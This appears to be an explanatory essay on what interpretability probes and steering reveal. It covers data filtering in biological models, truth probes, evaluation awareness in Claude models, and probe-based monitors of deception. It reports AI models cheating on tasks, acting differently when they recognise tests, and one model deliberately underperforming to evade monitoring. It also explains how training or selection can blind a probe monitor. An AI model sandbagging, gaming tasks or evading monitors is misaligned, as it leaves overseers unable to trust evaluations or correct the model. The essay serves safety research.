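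*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Evo 2's hidden layers held more information than its output revealed. It compared predictions with laboratory measurements by the size of their rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for no relation. Evo 2's own probabilities had an average correlation of 0.034 with the measured effects of mutations. A linear probe on its hidden states reached 0.159, roughly the same as ESM-2, a protein model trained on unfiltered data. In a second test, on how virulent influenza strains are in mice, the probe on the best layer reached 0.46.

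The comparison with ESM-2 is uneven because the probe was trained on labelled measurements, while ESM-2's score came from its output without them. A better comparison is the control, in which Wei and colleagues probed Llama 3.1, a text model not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2's correlations were 53 and 77 percent higher than Llama's, which were therefore about 0.10 and 0.26. So more than half of each correlation could be obtained without any training on genomes.

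The remainder is evidence that Evo 2 learned something relevant to the excluded viruses. Viruses use the same genetic code as their hosts, and some of what a model learns from other genomes probably applies to them, so their absence from the training data doesn't mean the model has no information about them. But even a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, and Wei and colleagues state that their findings do not directly indicate a real-world threat. The experiment also doesn't measure how much knowledge the filter kept out, which would require a second Evo 2 trained on the unfiltered data.

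### What filtering removes and how long the effect lasts

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) compared protein models trained on data with and without viral proteins. They trained the models from scratch using the ESM-2 design, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

Filtering reduced the gains from larger model size on viral proteins but barely changed them on other proteins. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the models' correlation with measured mutation effects on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by 0.232 without filtering and by 0.231 with it. The gap on viral proteins therefore grew with size, reaching 0.124 at the largest.

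Maiwald and colleagues also found a loss inside the models. They trained probes on the attention weights, which measure how much a model draws on one position in a protein when it processes another. The probes predicted which parts of a protein touch when it folds, even though they are far apart in its sequence. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the probes' precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points and slightly raised it on other proteins. However, a single viral family accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences.

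Fine-tuning the models on the excluded proteins undid the protection, restoring nearly all the lost performance. Under the researchers' price assumptions, the computing cost was 47 to 79 dollars for the largest model, about 14 dollars at 650 million parameters, and about 1 dollar at 150 million.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of restoring a model could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. It could, but part of the increase arises because larger models need more computing per token. Between the two largest sizes, the cost per token rose 4.1 times and the total cost rose between 3 and 6 times, so the largest model may not have needed more data. If the cost grew only in proportion to model size, restoring a model 100 times larger would cost less than 8,000 dollars, which would not deter a well-funded group.

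Fine-tuning the filtered models on viral proteins recovered the missing knowledge with less than half a percent as many tokens as pretraining. The fine-tuning data supplied what filtering had removed, so this quick recovery does not show that the knowledge was in the models all along. The models had kept a general knowledge of proteins, which made viral ones quick to learn.

Another experiment gives better evidence of transfer. The researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on mutation measurements from non-viral proteins, and its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. An unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning still had a correlation 0.091 higher.

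Filtering therefore supports the claim that a model performs worse on the excluded subject as released, but not that it will stay that way once someone has the weights and suitable data. Filtering still seems worth doing. Maiwald and colleagues cite work on text models in which undoing filtering took orders of magnitude more computing than undoing safeguards added after pretraining, such as unlearning. They recommend combining filtering with controls on access to the models or the data. Their results give some support to data controls, because the models mostly needed data from a viral family to do well on that family.

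These conclusions come from one training run per model and one design. The tests measured how well models predict protein properties, and nobody has yet established how such scores relate to the ability to cause harm.

### A truth probe in Gemma

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examine the second inference, from what a probe reads to what the model does, in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They gave the language model Gemma-2-9B prompts containing a factual statement and an instruction to answer incorrectly. A linear probe on a middle layer could still tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98).

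To find out which parts of the hidden state matter to the probe and which to the answer, they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that approximates a hidden state *h* as a sum of a small number of directions from a large learned list. Each direction *dᵢ*, called a feature, has an activation *fᵢ*, which is zero for most inputs. The score of a probe with weights *w* is then roughly

w·h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

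Tiwari and colleagues ranked 16,384 features by the size of w·dᵢ, the feature's weight in the probe, and then by how strongly a small change in *fᵢ* would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although fewer than one would be expected by chance.

They then removed features from the hidden state and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 54 features that ranked highly in both lists flipped 27 percent of answers. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The next table compares removing sets of 16 features with removing the probe's whole direction.

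| Removed from the hidden state | Answers flipped, % |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1 |
| Features chosen by probe weight and activation together | 17.6 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1 |
| Features with the largest probe weights | 6.1 |
| Features to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4 |
| Random features | 0.8 |

The first row matters most for a safety analyst. Removing the probe's direction changed nearly a fifth of the answers, so the model uses something that this probe reads. The study also shows that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which of the things it reads affect the answer.

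One reason is that the weights don't reflect how active each feature is. A feature with a probe weight of 2 that is almost never active contributes less to the average score than one with a weight of 0.5 that is always active. Taking activation into account, as in the second row, nearly tripled the number of flips.

The difference between shared and probe-only features also shrinks under a stricter test. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested their removal on the other half, removing shared features flipped 12.2 percent of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5 percent. The flips did not make the model more honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", while the share of factually correct answers fell from 40 to 33 percent.

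Other models show a similar mismatch between what a probe can read and what controls the output. To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of a direction to its hidden state and observe how its output changes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for a probe was not the best for steering.

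An analyst who steers a model only along a linear probe's direction could underestimate how much the model uses a concept. Suppose the concept raises two coordinates of the hidden state by 1 each, but the second coordinate has a variance of 9 instead of 1. The best linear probe gives the coordinates weights of 1 and 1/9, because the second is noisier. The average difference that the concept makes is (1, 1), and steering works better in directions closer to that difference.

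### Signs that a model treats a task as a test

Laboratories now face this question most often with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will look too good. The model may mention the test in its written reasoning, or the recognition may show only in its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measures the two separately in six open-weight models. It uses probes to detect the internal signal, a second language model to score what the model writes, and steering to look for effects on behaviour.

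Examining a model's activations can reveal that it recognises a test even when its text doesn't mention this. A paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a method that turns activations into written explanations. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these explanations indicated in some cases that the model was treating the situation as a test without saying so, and the researchers corroborated this with other methods. Anthropic's 2026 report on the abilities and safety of Claude Sonnet 5 (its system card) states that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

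Steering gives more direct evidence that a model uses the information. The researcher Tim Hua describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 to suppress evaluation awareness, which sometimes made misaligned responses more common. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppressing directions related to evaluation awareness made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

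Given these findings, the models probably use something related to evaluation awareness in at least some situations. But a direction that distinguishes tests from real use may also represent general suspicion of the user, since many safety tests involve suspicious requests. Suppressing it could make a model more compliant even if recognising the test had not affected its behaviour. The steered vectors may also fall outside the range the model normally produces, as with the erasure experiments on BERT. Comparisons with random directions of the same length, and with directions for ordinary suspicion, would help separate these explanations.

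Anthropic reported another measure for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of the test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 had such scores in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

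*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) mainly objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on behaviour. The objection is fair, because a judge's finding that awareness shaped a choice is an interpretation of the evidence. Only a comparison with the awareness removed would measure its effect.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) makes a related comparison using only models' behaviour, without looking inside them. The models were given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the work very tentative, and the result covers one artificial task and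 one sentence, chosen because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests. The experiment shows that telling Fable 5.2 about a test can change its behaviour. It doesn't measure how often the model recognises a test unprompted.

### Why a monitor can work on unused information

A probe can be a good monitor even if it reads something the model doesn't use, as long as that signal reliably accompanies whatever the probe is meant to detect. Suppose the bird charity wants to publish its photographs without revealing rare nests. It could train a probe to detect nests from the encoder's vectors and hold back every picture the probe flags. The head that names the bird's family may ignore nests, but this would not make the probe less accurate.

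Anthropic used internal features this way while training Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b* of the online summary, an automated system sampled training transcripts and looked for unusually strong activity in features linked to concepts such as deception and distress. It flagged transcripts in the top 1 percent, grouped them and filtered them for worrying behaviour.

The later filtering is essential because most flags will be false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose 1 transcript in 10,000 involves deception, and a probe flags 90 percent of those along with 1 percent of the others. In a million transcripts, it flags 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 non-deceptive ones. Fewer than 1 flag in 100 is correct, but reviewers have about 10,000 transcripts to check instead of a million. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee even this reduction, which depends, as with the X-ray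 models, on performance at the threshold in use.

### When such a monitor fails

A monitor built on a correlation fails when the correlation changes. Researchers usually have few natural examples of a model deceiving people, so they often train probes on staged ones, such as answers to an instruction to lie. A probe may then learn to recognise the instruction or the format of the task. Tiwari and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which accurate probes detected the task format instead of the kind of reasoning they were meant to detect. Testing a probe on new examples from the same staged collection would not reveal this problem.

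The probe may also measure something other than what its user needs. The truth probe in Gemma classifies statements as true or false, which is different from detecting whether the model is lying. To catch a lie, a monitor would have to compare the probe's output with the model's answer. The monitor would still miss false answers that come from ignorance, because the hidden state might then represent the false statement as true.

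Training against a probe creates another risk. Suppose a hidden state stores a sign of deception in two coordinates, and the output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first can be perfectly accurate. But if developers train the model to lower the probe's score, training can set the first coordinate to zero without changing any output, so the deception continues and the probe no longer detects it. If the probe reads the second coordinate instead, lowering its score will change the output unless training also moves the information elsewhere.

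Whether a model uses the information a probe reads has little effect on the probe's initial accuracy as a monitor, but a considerable effect on how easily training can defeat it. Developers could also defeat the monitor unintentionally. If they repeatedly discard model versions that the probe flags, they may end up choosing one in which the probe no longer works. Keeping some probes out of all training and selection decisions reduces this risk.

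Even ordinary updates can change the directions that a probe relies on, so developers need to retest the probe on each new version. They may not always have to train a new one from scratch. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, probes transferred to a different model kept 81 to 91 percent of their advantage over chance, using a linear map between the two models' hidden states that was fitted on neutral text. The 9 to 19 percent loss could still matter for a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms.

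### Internal evidence beside behavioural tests

The case for giving internal evidence substantial weight starts from the limits of behavioural tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The model's written reasoning is not a dependable substitute. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, argues that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

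The 43 percent figure for Mythos 5.2 shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5 percent of tasks, but never when awareness of a test shapes its choices. If awareness shapes its choices in 43 percent of tests, and equally often in every kind of test, the tests will show misbehaviour in 0.57 × 5 = 2.85 percent of cases. The true rate in real use would be about 1.75 times the measured rate. The understatement could be much larger if awareness is concentrated in the tests most likely to provoke misbehaviour, and there may be almost no understatement if awareness seldom changes what the model does. We can't tell which is true from the percentage alone.

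Behavioural tests, however, are the most direct measure of what people care about, and an internal signal can be interpreted only by comparing it with behaviour. Barez and colleagues also write that it is unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internal workings are adequate for these failures. They list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks. For example, developers might release a model because a deception probe detected nothing, although the probe had never been trained or tested on the kind of deception the model engages in.

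The most defensible position is to weigh internal evidence differently depending on what it suggests. A well-controlled sign of evaluation awareness is a good reason to trust a clean test result less, even before anyone has shown that the awareness changes behaviour, because the effort of checking is small compared with the possible harm. A single probe that detects no problem is only weak evidence of safety. If a model misbehaves in a realistic test, reassuring internal evidence should not outweigh that result.

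When the two kinds of evidence disagree, developers can repeat the behavioural test with the model unchanged, with its internal signal of evaluation awareness suppressed, and with random internal changes of the same size, then compare the rates of misbehaviour. They could also rewrite the tasks to look more like real use. If misbehaviour rises both under suppression and on the more realistic tasks, but not after the random changes, the original results were probably too favourable. If it rises only under suppression, the suppression may have made the model less cautious in some other way, and the developers would need a more precise intervention before drawing a conclusion.
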